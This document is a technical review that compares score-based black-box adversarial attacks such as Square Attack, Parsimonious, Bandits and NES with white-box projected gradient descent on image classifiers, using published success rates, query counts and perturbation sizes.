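# How score-based attacks compare with projected gradient descent on image classifiers: measured gaps in success rate and perturbation size

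## The two kinds of attack and how they are compared

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, and the alterations that fool it can be too faint for a person to notice. Researchers make such images to find out how easily a classifier fails.

The difficulty of fooling an image classifier depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute its gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error, and then change all the pixels at once in the direction that increases the error. This is a white-box attack, and its standard form is projected gradient descent (PGD). Someone attacking a commercial image-recognition service doesn't have the weights. For each picture, the service returns a score for each class,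 and a score-based attack uses only those scores.

PGD has much more information than a score-based attack, so we would expect it to do better. Since 2017 researchers have measured whether it always does, and by how much, mostly on three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). Some of the networks they attack are undefended, meaning they were trained in the ordinary way. Others have gone through adversarial training, which mixes adversarial examples, usually made with PGD, into the training data.

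### What counts as an adversarial example

An attacker who could change a picture without limit would simply swap the cat for a dog. The usual remedy is a perturbation bound, written ε. Let pixel values run from 0 to 1, let fₖ(x) be the model's score for class k on image x, and let y be the correct class. An image x′ is then an adversarial example for x if

- the class with the highest score at x′ is not y,
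- ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε in the chosen norm, and
- every value of x′ still lies between 0 and 1.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use this definition, and the other attack papers use close relatives of it.

Most comparisons measure perturbation size with one of two norms. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so a bound of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) gives an MNIST example in which an l2 bound of 3 lets an attacker change ten pixels by 0.9 each or all 784 by about 0.1.

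Unless a study states otherwise, any wrong class counts as success. A targeted attack is harder because it has to produce one particular wrong class. This comparison excludes attacks that use only the predicted label and no scores. Those attacks need thousands of queries where a good score-based attack may need dozens, according to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026).

### Projected gradient descent

PGD treats the attack as an optimisation problem: raise the model's loss L as high as possible without leaving the allowed set. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. For the l-infinity norm, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

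xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, the sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point in it. For this norm, the projection is clipping. With a bound of 8 and a step of 2 on the 0–255 scale, a pixel whose original value is 100 may range from 92 to 108. Four steps in the same direction take it to the limit, and clipping stops it from going further.

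For the l2 norm the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · ∇L(xₜ, y) / ‖∇L(xₜ, y)‖₂ )

and the projection shrinks the total change back to length ε whenever it has grown longer. The two formulas look different but follow one rule, which Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, spell out: among all steps of unit size in the norm at hand, take the one with the largest inner product with the gradient. Under l-infinity every coordinate may move by the full amount at no extra charge, so the best step moves all of them, and only the signs matter. Under l2 a large move in one coordinate uses up length that another could have had.

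The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack, takes a single step of size ε from the original image. PGD repeats smaller steps, often from a random starting point, and can restart many times. Mądry's group started it from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients would find much better solutions than PGD. The conjecture does not cover other kinds of attack.

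### Recovering a gradient from scores

A score-based attack runs in a loop: propose an image, submit it, read the scores, decide what to try next. Each submission with its returned scores is one query. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) gives a formal version in which the attacker has a query budget and drives down the margin loss,

M(x) = f_y(x) − max over k ≠ y of fₖ(x),

the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival. A negative margin means that the model has changed its answer. If the budget runs out first, the attack has failed on that image.

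The main score-based algorithms date from 2018 and 2019 and are still in regular use. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (November 2026) builds on six of them: NES, ZO-signSGD, Bandits, SignHunter, SimBA and Square Attack. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) lists Parsimonious, Square Attack and SignHunter as related methods.

One way to proceed is to reconstruct the missing gradient and then run PGD on the reconstruction. Nudge the image by a small amount δ in some direction v, and the change in the loss tells how steep the loss is in that direction:

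v · ∇L(x) ≈ ( L(x + δv) − L(x) ) / δ

Doing this for one pixel value at a time recovers the whole gradient but takes an impractical number of queries. The ImageNet classifier Inception v3 has 268,203 input values, so a single gradient requires 268,204 queries, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step. The ZOO attack of 2017 started from this idea and added several techniques to reduce the number of queries.

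**NES**, short for natural evolution strategies, gives up on the separate coordinates and probes in random directions. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, draw n vectors uᵢ of Gaussian noise, query the model on both sides of the image along each one, and average:

ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ [ F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ) ] · uᵢ

F is the quantity the attacker wants to increase, and σ sets the size of the probes. Each term adds a multiple of uᵢ to the sum, positive if F rises along uᵢ and negative if it falls. For small σ, each bracket is close to 2σ times the inner product of uᵢ with the true gradient, so the sum averaged over many draws approaches the gradient. The attack then takes a PGD step using the sign of ĝ. At 100 queries per estimate, a budget of 10,000 queries allows 100 steps.

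With so few probes, each estimate is very noisy. For n pairs of queries on an image with d values, its cosine with the true gradient is typically about √(n/d), or 0.014 for 50 pairs on Inception v3. One step along such an estimate does very little, but over a hundred steps the random parts mostly cancel while the small true component adds up. The total does not need to be accurate either. In an experiment on 1,000 ImageNet images, the Bandits team set a random 20% of the gradient's signs correctly, set the rest at random, and took a single step with ε = 0.05. More than 60% of the images were misclassified, though only about three in five signs were correct.

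**SPSA** (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) uses the same two-sided formula as NES, but sets each entry of a probe direction to +1 or −1 with equal chance instead of drawing it from a normal distribution. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turned this older optimisation method into an attack and applied it to the margin loss. They also tried NES and ZOO, and thought the choice among such methods mattered relatively little. ZO-signSGD is a closely related method that probes on one side only and steps by the sign of the estimated gradient.

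**Bandits** estimates the gradient using what an attacker knows about it in advance. Ilyas and colleagues, who introduced the method, proved that NES is nearly equivalent to least-squares estimation, and that least squares is the best one can do with few queries and no prior knowledge of the gradient. But gradients at successive steps of an attack are similar, with a cosine of about 0.9, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient values. Bandits therefore carries a running estimate v from step to step. Each round draws one random direction u, queries the model at the image displaced along v + δu and along v − δu, and shifts v toward the side with the higher loss. The image then takes a PGD step along v, so it moves after every two queries, whereas NES may use a hundred queries per step. Because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, v holds one value per square tile,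 which makes the search space on ImageNet about 36 times smaller by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's count.

**SignHunter**, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's own attack, estimates only the signs of the gradient, since an l-infinity step doesn't use the magnitudes. It begins with a vector of plus and minus ones and flips every entry. If the loss falls, it flips them back. It then does the same to the first half of the entries, the second half, each quarter, each eighth, and so on down to single entries. It can test blocks separately because the slope of the loss along a sign vector q is the sum Σ qᵢgᵢ, where g is the gradient, so each coordinate contributes independently. If finite differences approximate the slope well, a full pass is guaranteed to do at least as well as FGSM. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly estimate that a full pass on ImageNet takes about 536,000 queries, far more than any normal budget allows,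 so in practice the attack relies on its early flips of large blocks. Each query also perturbs the image as much as the bound allows, so it is also an attempt at an adversarial example.

### Searching without a gradient

The remaining attacks never form a gradient estimate. They change the image, look at the score, and keep what helps.

The **Parsimonious** attack searches only the corners of the l-infinity box, where every pixel value changes by exactly +ε or −ε. Moon, An and Song (2019) proposed it in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, after running PGD to convergence on CIFAR-10 and finding that it changed most pixel values by one of those two amounts. The attack chooses which blocks of pixels get +ε and gives the rest −ε. On ImageNet the blocks start at 32 by 32 pixels, giving 192 blocks across the three colour channels. The attack measures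 how much switching each block to +ε would increase the loss, switches the blocks with the largest gains, then checks whether switching any of them back would help. It then cuts every block into four and repeats. To save queries, it keeps the old gains in a ranked list and rechecks only the top entry. This shortcut is safe if gains can only shrink as more blocks switch. Moon and colleagues give a small counterexample in which gains grow, but the property holds well enough in practice for the search to work. The attack has no step size to tune, and most successful attacks finish while the blocks are still large.

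**SimBA**, the Simple Black-box Attack, is the shortest of these algorithms, at under 20 lines of code. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, fix a set of directions at right angles to one another, either single pixel values or low-frequency wave patterns from the discrete cosine transform. The attack picks a direction at random, adds a step of size α along it, and checks whether the probability of the correct class has dropped. If not, it tries subtracting the step. Whether or not either change works, it never uses that direction again. Each update uses 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average. Adding or subtracting lowers the probability for 98% of the wave patterns, compared with 73% of single pixels.

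Because the directions are orthogonal, the l2 length of the total change after T updates is at most α√T, by the Pythagorean theorem. With the paper's step size of α = 0.2, reaching a length of 5 therefore takes at least 625 updates. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that orthogonality also has a drawback, since each update adds only a little and later updates cannot undo a poor one.

*BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, classifies Parsimonious, SimBA and Square Attack as random search methods. The label fits Parsimonious least well, because it searches its blocks fairly systematically.

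### Square Attack step by step

Most later comparisons with PGD use Square Attack as the score-based attack. Its l-infinity version works as follows.

1. **Start with stripes.** The attack covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, each colour channel gets +ε or −ε at random. Convolutional networks are unusually sensitive to this pattern, and on some images it is enough by itself, which makes the whole attack one query long.
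2. **Choose a square.** A parameter p gives the share of the image to change, and the side of the square is the whole number nearest to √p times the image width. With the authors' setting of p = 0.05 and a picture 299 pixels wide, the first squares measure 67 pixels across. The position is random.
3. **Recolour it.** Inside the square, each colour channel moves by +2ε or −2ε as a whole. Every value was already at one of its two limits, so after clipping the channel sits entirely at +ε or entirely at −ε. The perturbation therefore uses nearly all of its allowance at every moment.
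4. **Query and compare.** If the margin loss is lower than the best so far, the square stays. Otherwise the attack throws it away. Each round costs exactly one query.
5. **Shrink the squares.** With 10,000 rounds available, p halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 of them. By the end the squares on the 299-pixel image are 4 pixels wide.

The attack stops as soon as the model's answer changes.

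The paper tests parts of the design separately on an undefended ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, with ε = 0.05. When the attack changes scattered pixels with independent signs, successful attacks need 401 queries on average. Gathering the same number of pixels into a square reduces the average to 153, and using a single sign for each colour channel of the square reduces it to 73. Replacing the stripes with random noise raises the average only to 91 but more than doubles the median, from 11 to 26. The paper argues that squares help because a convolutional network applies small square filters to an image, and a solid square covers more complete filter positions than any other shape of equal area.

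The l2 version works differently because it limits the perturbation's total length, so a larger change in one part of the image requires a smaller one elsewhere. It picks two windows, erases the perturbation in one, and uses the freed length for a new high-contrast pattern in the other. Neither version uses real or estimated gradients, so gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples exist, does not interfere with either.

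### Robust accuracy and success rate

Papers report the outcome of an attack in two ways. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Success rate is the share of initially correct images that the attack turns into errors. The second measure leaves out images that the model got wrong from the start, which Guo and colleagues do explicitly so as not to inflate the result. The conversion needs only the clean accuracy, the accuracy before any attack:

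success rate = (clean accuracy − robust accuracy) / clean accuracy

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested Mądry's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at an l-infinity bound of 8/255. Of 10,000 test images the network classified 8,714 correctly. After AutoAttack, their fixed ensemble of three white-box attacks and Square Attack, 4,404 were left. The ensemble had turned 4,310 images out of 8,714, a success rate of 49.5%. The same conversion works for single attacks on that network:

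| Attack | Robust accuracy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.14% | – |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 53.10% | 39.1% |
| PGD with automatic step size, 100 steps | 44.75% | 48.6% |
| AutoAttack | 44.04% | 49.5% |

The gap between PGD and Square Attack is 8.35 points in robust accuracy and 9.6 points in success rate. These figures differ only because robust accuracy is measured over all test images, and success rate over the images the model classified correctly before the attack. The lower a model's clean accuracy, the more the two figures differ. A failure rate of 50.5% in one paper and a robust accuracy of 44.04% in another may well be the same result.

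From here on, the success-rate gap is PGD's success rate minus the score-based attack's, in percentage points, so it is negative when the score-based attack succeeds more often. Definitions of success vary. In the NES paper, Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks and counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the image the chosen target class.

The success-rate gap is also zero whenever the bound is large enough for both attacks to succeed on every image, even if one needs much larger changes than the other. An alternative is to hold success fixed and compare the size of the change each attack needed. The perturbation-size gap is the difference or ratio between those sizes.

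### Steps and queries

A PGD step and a query are not equivalent, so allowing the same number of each would not put the two attacks on equal terms. A PGD step has a forward pass, which runs the image through the network to get the loss, and a backward pass, which works back through the layers to get the gradient. A query is a forward pass only. The PGD step takes modestly more computing time but gives the attacker far more information, because the backward pass computes the slope of the loss for every input value at once, while a query returns one list of scores.

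The literature has no agreed way to convert PGD steps into queries. Moon and colleagues list the 20 steps of their PGD run in a column headed "queries", next to averages in the hundreds and thousands for the score-based attacks. On ImageNet, those 20 steps could also be counted as 40 forward and backward passes through the network, or as more than five million queries, since rebuilding each gradient one value at a time would take 268,204 queries. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly compare 5,000 queries with a PGD run of 100 steps and 50 restarts, which makes 5,000 backward passes, but those passes provide far more information than the same number of queries.

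A white-box attacker runs the model on their own hardware, while a score-based attacker may have to pay the model's owner for each query. In 2018, the image service Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. A year later, Guo and colleagues estimated that some rival attacks would cost up to $150 per image at Google's rate of $1.50 per thousand queries, so they left most of them out of their test on Google's service. Query budgets therefore constrain score-based attacks but have no counterpart in white-box attacks. Even among score-based attacks, iteration limits can't be compared directly with query budgets, because one iteration can take several queries. SimBA's limit of 10,000 iterations allows up to 20,000 queries, twice the budget that other papers commonly set.

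### Every attack gives an upper bound

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and that have no adversarial example within the bound. An attack that finds an adversarial example proves the model is not robust on that image, but an attack that finds none may have missed one. The robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore at least as high as the true figure, and usually higher. Uesato and colleagues call this gap, measured in the model's loss, the model's obscurity to that attack. They warn that a model can score well against a weak attack because of high obscurity and still have hardly any robustness.

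A mathematical certificate, which proves a minimum robust accuracy, occasionally shows how loose an attack's upper bound is. One MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested has a certified robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack reduced its measured accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value is between these figures. PGD with the cross-entropy loss, run alone, reduced it only to 95.32%, which is above that range. Most networks have no such certificate, so the best estimate is the lowest accuracy that any attack has reached. Combining attacks improves this estimate because two attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different images.

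The best possible white-box attack is at least as strong as the best possible score-based one, because a white-box attacker can ignore the gradients and submit queries instead. But PGD is only one white-box algorithm, so a score-based attack can still have a higher success rate. PGD uses gradients, which describe the loss in an infinitesimally small neighbourhood of the current image. A score-based attack compares scores at points some distance apart, which can be more useful on a jagged loss surface. Moon and colleagues present white-box PGD as the upper bound for their experiments, but the Parsimonious attack beats it in one of them.

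## Attack papers' tests on undefended networks

The Parsimonious attack beat PGD on an adversarially trained network. On undefended networks, PGD succeeds on almost every image, so a score-based attack can at best match its success rate. The papers that introduced score-based attacks mostly measured how close they come to PGD on ImageNet, with an l-infinity bound of 0.05 and 10,000 queries per image.

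### One network at three bounds

The 2019 comparison by Moon and colleagues is the most useful of these tests because it includes PGD and also covers smaller bounds. It used the Inception v3 network. At the standard bound, PGD took 20 steps of size 0.01 on each of 10,000 correctly classified images. The table shows success rates and, in brackets, the gap to PGD in percentage points.

| Bound | PGD | Parsimonious | Bandits | NES |
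|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 98.5% (1.4) | 94.9% (5.0) | 80.3% (19.6) |
| 0.03 | 99.9% | 95.9% (4.0) | 91.3% (8.6) | 74.8% (25.1) |
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 81.3% (18.2) | 72.4% (27.1) | 48.2% (51.3) |

Cutting the perturbation bound to a fifth lowers PGD's success rate by 0.4 points and Parsimonious's by 17. Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, reran two score-based attacks, Parsimonious and Bandits, on Inception v3 and came within 1.5 points of the earlier rates at bounds of 0.01 and 0.03. Their own best attack uses CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that draws random perturbations and shifts its sampling towards the ones that worked. At 0.01 it succeeded on 80.4% of images, about the same as the 80.3% they measured for Parsimonious.

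A simple model explains why a tighter bound widens the gap. It assumes that the correct class's lead over the next-highest-scoring class shrinks linearly as the perturbation grows. PGD moves every pixel value in the best direction, and for each image it changes the network's answer once the bound reaches some value ε*. A score-based attack that has used up its queries has found a worse direction, which reduces the lead only a fraction r as fast, so it needs a bound of ε*/r. The image adds to the gap when the bound lies between ε* and ε*/r. If r = 0.2 and PGD can fool the network on an image at 0.004, the score-based attack needs 0.02, so both attacks succeed at 0.05 but only PGD succeeds at 0.01.

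Real networks are not linear, but the measurements fit this picture. PGD at a bound of 0.01 succeeds more often than Parsimonious at 0.05, so Parsimonious with 10,000 queries needs at least five times PGD's bound to reach a success rate of 98.5%. The fraction r also grows with the number of queries. At the tighter bound, coarse blocks of pixels are often not enough, and the median successful Parsimonious attack takes 1,249 queries instead of 237. The gap can't keep widening as the bound shrinks, because PGD also fails at a small enough bound, and the gap is zero when the bound is zero.

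### Square Attack and its rivals

Andriushchenko and colleagues left PGD out of their main ImageNet tests, but each score-based attack's failure rate is still an upper limit on the success-rate gap, because PGD cannot succeed on more than 100% of images. They attacked three networks with 1,000 images and 10,000 queries per image, and took the Parsimonious and CMA-ES figures from those attacks' own papers.

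| Attack | Bound | Failures, Inception v3 | Failures, ResNet-50 | Failures, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 0.05 | 3.4% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Parsimonious | 0.05 | 1.5% | – | – |
| SignHunter | 0.05 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| CMA-ES | 0.05 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Square Attack | 0.05 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Square Attack | 4/255 | 5.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

By 2020, the gap at 0.05 had nearly disappeared on these networks. That bound equals 12.75 levels out of 255, and the Square Attack paper notes that all the attacks produce visible changes at that size. The last row uses a bound of 4/255, about 0.016, at which the changes are imperceptible. At this smaller bound, Square Attack's failure rate on Inception v3 rises from 0.3% to 5.4%, and its median query count rises from 24 to 391. It still fails on at most 0.5% of images on the other two networks.

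### Which design choices save queries

In the Square Attack ablation on ResNet-50, the full design needed 73 queries on average, while scattered pixels needed 401. Rectangles with the same expected area needed 93, so most of the benefit came from grouping the pixels together and a little from making the patch square. Giving all three colour channels the same sign raised the average to 129. Horizontal stripes (83 queries) and random squares (90) were somewhat worse starting patterns than vertical stripes.

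The size of the first squares matters less, with the average staying below 140 queries whether they cover 1.25% or 40% of the image. Ten runs with different random seeds gave an average of 72 queries with a standard deviation of 2, so the differences between designs are much larger than chance would produce. Every version in the l-infinity ablation eventually fooled the classifier on all the images, so the experiment shows which choices save queries but not which ones raise the success rate.

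Meunier's group divided each image into equal tiles, added +ε or −ε at random to each tile, and submitted the result once. This fooled convolutional networks surprisingly often, and the best number of tiles was the same for all three architectures they tried. Plain random search over tiled noise with a bound of 0.05 fooled Inception v3 on 37.9% of images within 10,000 queries, and half of those successes took six queries or fewer. Almost any blocky pattern works on many of the images in these tests, which explains the very low median query counts in this literature.

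The shape of the perturbation seems to matter more than the rule for updating it. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) compares NES with consensus hopping, which also samples around a point but moves to an average of the samples that gives more weight to the better ones. The two methods performed about equally well in all of the paper's experiments.

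### How the gap closes as the budget grows

An attack's success rate is much lower after its first queries than after 10,000. Half of its successes occur by its median query count, so the median gives a second point on the curve of success rate against queries. The next table shows this point for each attack, calculated from Moon and colleagues' Inception v3 results.

| Attack | Bound | Median queries | Success by then | Gap to PGD by then | Gap at 10,000 queries |
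|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious | 0.05 | 237 | 49% | 51 | 1.4 |
| Bandits | 0.05 | 286 | 47% | 52 | 5.0 |
| NES | 0.05 | 900 | 40% | 60 | 19.6 |
| Parsimonious | 0.01 | 1,249 | 41% | 59 | 18.2 |
| Bandits | 0.01 | 1,374 | 36% | 63 | 27.1 |
| NES | 0.01 | 3,000 | 24% | 75 | 51.3 |

Parsimonious trails PGD's success rate by 1.4 percentage points when allowed 10,000 queries, but would trail it by about 50 points on the same network if limited to 237.

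Square Attack reaches the halfway point much sooner, after 24 queries on Inception v3, 11 on ResNet-50 and one on VGG-16, where the opening stripes alone fool about half of the images. Its lead over other score-based attacks also depends on the query budget. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' curves, with fewer than 200 queries, it is about 20 percentage points ahead of an attack based on Bayesian optimisation. Between 100 and 1,000 queries on Inception v3, it leads every rival by more than 10 points. At 10,000 queries, it leads CMA-ES by half a point.

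### Targeted attacks need a larger budget

For targeted attacks, these papers raise the budget to 100,000 queries and keep the bound at 0.05. In Moon's test on 1,000 images, PGD took 200 small steps and succeeded on every image. Parsimonious reached 99.9%, NES 99.7% and Bandits 92.3%. In the Square Attack paper's test, that attack also succeeded on every image.

These success rates are due mostly to the extra queries. The median successful NES attack took 12,650 queries and the median Bandits attack 18,642, so with the usual limit of 10,000, both would have failed on more than half of the images, and the gap to PGD would have been over 50 points. Parsimonious had a median of 5,373 and Square Attack 2,859, so more than half of their successful attacks would have finished within that limit.

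NES beats Bandits in this targeted test but is well behind it in the untargeted one. Tuning may partly explain the targeted ranking. The Bandits paper gives no targeted results, so Moon and colleagues had to find their own settings for Bandits, whereas they could adjust published settings for NES.

### Why these tests cannot rank strong attacks

The 20-step PGD run already succeeds on 99.9% of images at 0.05, so a stronger attack could score at most 0.1 points higher. A white-box attack with thousands of steps and many restarts would have almost the same success rate in this test, even if it were far stronger on difficult networks. The 1.4-point gap at 0.05 therefore shows that Parsimonious can fool Inception v3 nearly as often as a short PGD run can. It doesn't show that the two attacks are nearly equal in strength, and the 18-point gap at 0.01 suggests that they are not.

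Score-based attacks now have the same problem. With 1,000 test images, failure rates of 0.3% and 0.0% differ by only three images. An attack with no failures in 1,000 could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3%. Papers therefore now compare query counts, which still differ between attacks when success rates do not.

### Tuning, baselines and a bug

In nearly all of these papers, the people who ran the comparison had also invented one of the attacks, so they had more reason to tune their own method well than its rivals. Moon's group took some care to tune the rivals, getting up-to-date Bandits settings from its authors and retuning both NES and Bandits for the smaller bounds. Attacks with many settings are easier to run badly, and when the group varied the settings, the results for Bandits changed much more than those for Parsimonious, which has only its initial block size to set.

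A programming error in the published Bandits code had a larger effect than most of the differences between attacks. The networks were trained on standardised images, whose pixel values had been shifted and rescaled. The code skipped this step when selecting the images that the network classified correctly, so it tested the attack on the wrong set. Images that a network classifies correctly even without standardisation are probably harder than average to attack, which would explain why the error made Bandits look weak.

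Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed the code and reran it. On VGG-16, the failure rate fell from 8.4% to 2.0%. On Inception v3, the average number of queries fell from 1,117 to 957, with slightly fewer failures, and the l2 failure rates also fell. The 6.4-point drop on VGG-16 is twice the largest difference between any two attacks in the corrected results at 0.05.

The choice of loss function can matter just as much. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) tested Square Attack on an undefended ResNet-50 with a perturbation bound of 8/255 and 15,000 queries. The attack succeeded on 98.7% of images with its usual margin loss and 85.0% with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy only lowers the correct class's score, while the margin loss also raises the score of its nearest rival. The paper's own method has a similar effect because, after a few steps, it picks the highest-scoring wrong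 class and targets it. This raised the success rate with cross-entropy to 98.0% but did not improve the margin-loss version. For targeted attacks, *Square Attack* uses cross-entropy instead, because with a margin loss the strongest competing class keeps changing and successive updates tend to cancel out.

Copied figures are another source of error. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) reports 100% success for its own attack within 3,500 queries, but with a slightly larger l-infinity change than its rivals. It says Square Attack needs 401 queries on average on ResNet-50. The Square Attack paper reports 73 for that network at 0.05, and the only 401 in its ablation is for the version with scattered pixels.

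### Vision transformers and other recent tests

The 2019 and 2020 tests use only convolutional networks. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and relate every patch to every other, so an attack built around square filters might work less well on them. Three papers from 2025 and 2026 include tests on an undefended ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer.

| Test | Bound | Attack | ViT-B/16 | Convolutional network |
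|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krone and colleagues | 0.05 | Square Attack | 99.9% | 99.6% (Inception v3) |
| | | RIBA | 100% | 99.2% |
| | | SimBA | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Tariolle and Yger | 8/255 | Square Attack, cross-entropy | 100% | 81% (ResNet-50) |
| | | SimBA | 46% | 43% |
| | | Bandits | 28% | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | 4/255 | PGD with automatic step size | 100% | 99.9% (ResNet-50) |
| | | GreedyPixel | 37.8% | 60.0% |

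The first rows come from *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026). Its attack, RIBA, trains two small models while it runs. One predicts from past queries how well a perturbation will work, and the other produces perturbations that the first predicts will work well. On the transformer, Square Attack failed on one image in 1,000, so PGD could beat it by at most 0.1 percentage points at this bound.

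Square Attack loses its fast start on the transformer, where its median rises to 102 queries from 31 on Inception v3. Krone and colleagues attribute this to its opening stripes, which its designers chose for convolutional networks. RIBA has a lower median on the transformer, at 79 queries, but a higher average, at 311 against Square Attack's 204, so it is faster on the typical image and slower on some difficult ones. On Inception v3, Square Attack is faster on most images, but on the hardest 5% it needs 2,779 queries on average and RIBA needs 2,069.

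The low success rates for Bandits in Tariolle and Yger's test are suspect. They gave Bandits 5,000 iterations and got between 25% and 49% on five networks. At almost the same bound, Moon's group measured 91.3% on Inception v3, with half of those successes coming within 520 queries. A smaller budget can't explain the gap, so the cause is probably the settings or the implementation. Tariolle and Yger also used only 100 images per network and deliberately chose the weaker loss for Square Attack to see how much their method could add, so their 81% on ResNet-50 is not a fair measure of Square Attack.

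Only the third paper, *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), compares a strong white-box attack with a query-based attack on an undefended transformer. With 20,000 queries, it found a gap of 62 points on ViT-B/16, 40 on ResNet-50 and 15 on VGG-19. The GreedyPixel attack goes through the image one pixel at a time, tries all eight combinations of +ε and −ε in the three colour channels, and keeps the best if it lowers the margin. It uses the gradients of a surrogate model to decide which pixels to try first, so it isn't a purely score-based attack.

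Even with that help, GreedyPixel can reach only a small part of an ImageNet image within its query limit. At eight queries per pixel, 20,000 queries cover 2,500 pixels, or 5% of a 224 by 224 image. On CIFAR-10, where 8,192 queries are enough to visit every pixel once, GreedyPixel succeeds on every image. It also succeeds on every ImageNet image when Wang and colleagues lift the query limit and let it order the pixels by the target model's own gradients. The 62-point gap is therefore due more to working pixel by pixel than to having only scores. The test did not include Square Attack, which in 2020 fooled a ResNet-50 on 99.7% of images at the same bound of 4/255 with half as many queries.

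## Tests that measure the smallest successful perturbation

The perturbation-size gap compares how much two attacks must change an image to reach the same success rate. It is still informative on undefended networks, where most success rates are near 100%.

### Turning PGD into a search for the smallest perturbation

PGD searches for the most damaging image within a given bound but doesn't minimize the change. Researchers therefore run it repeatedly with different bounds to find the smallest one at which it fools the network on a particular image. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of white-box attacks, does this for every attack that needs a fixed bound. The extended version (2024) gives the procedure, which for the l-infinity norm is as follows.

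1. Run the attack with a bound of 1/255.
2. If it fails, double the bound. If it succeeds, halve it. Continue until one bound has failed and another has succeeded.
3. Try a bound halfway between those two, keep the half in which failure turns into success, and repeat until the attack has run ten times in all.

Suppose PGD needs a perturbation of at least 5/255 to fool the network on some image. The first four runs fail at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 and succeed at 8/255. The other six runs narrow the interval from four levels to a sixteenth of a level. The benchmark allows 2,000 forward and backward passes per image for the whole search, so each of the ten runs gets about 100 PGD steps.

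An adversarial example within a small bound also lies within every larger one, so a perfect attack that succeeds at one bound would succeed at every larger bound. PGD sometimes fails at a bound where an example exists, so a search over bounds with PGD can overestimate the smallest perturbation but not underestimate it.

The same search works for score-based attacks, but each trial bound needs its own queries. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2020) allowed up to 20,000 queries at each bound, so trying ten bounds could take 200,000 queries per image. The resulting perturbation sizes show what an attacker could do with 20,000 queries if they already knew which bound to try.

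Minimum-norm attacks avoid the repeated runs because they treat the size of the perturbation as part of what they minimise.

### Reading a curve across and down

Let d(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation an attack found for image x. It is zero if the model was wrong from the start, and infinite if the attack never succeeded. The robust accuracy at a bound ε is then

ρ(ε) = the share of test images with d(x) > ε.

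This curve starts at the clean accuracy and falls as the perturbation bound ε grows. A stronger attack makes it fall sooner. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) also builds its curves by running a binary search on each image.

Two attacks on the same model give two curves with the same starting point. The vertical distance between the curves at a given bound is the difference in robust accuracy, and dividing it by the clean accuracy gives the success-rate gap. The horizontal distance at a given robust accuracy is the perturbation-size gap, which at 50% is the difference between the two median perturbation sizes.

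Two attacks can have similar success rates at one bound yet need very different perturbation sizes to reach the same success rate. In tests by Moon and colleagues on Inception v3, the success rates of Parsimonious and PGD differed by only 1.4 points at a bound of 0.05, but Parsimonious needed a bound more than five times PGD's to succeed on 98.5% of images.

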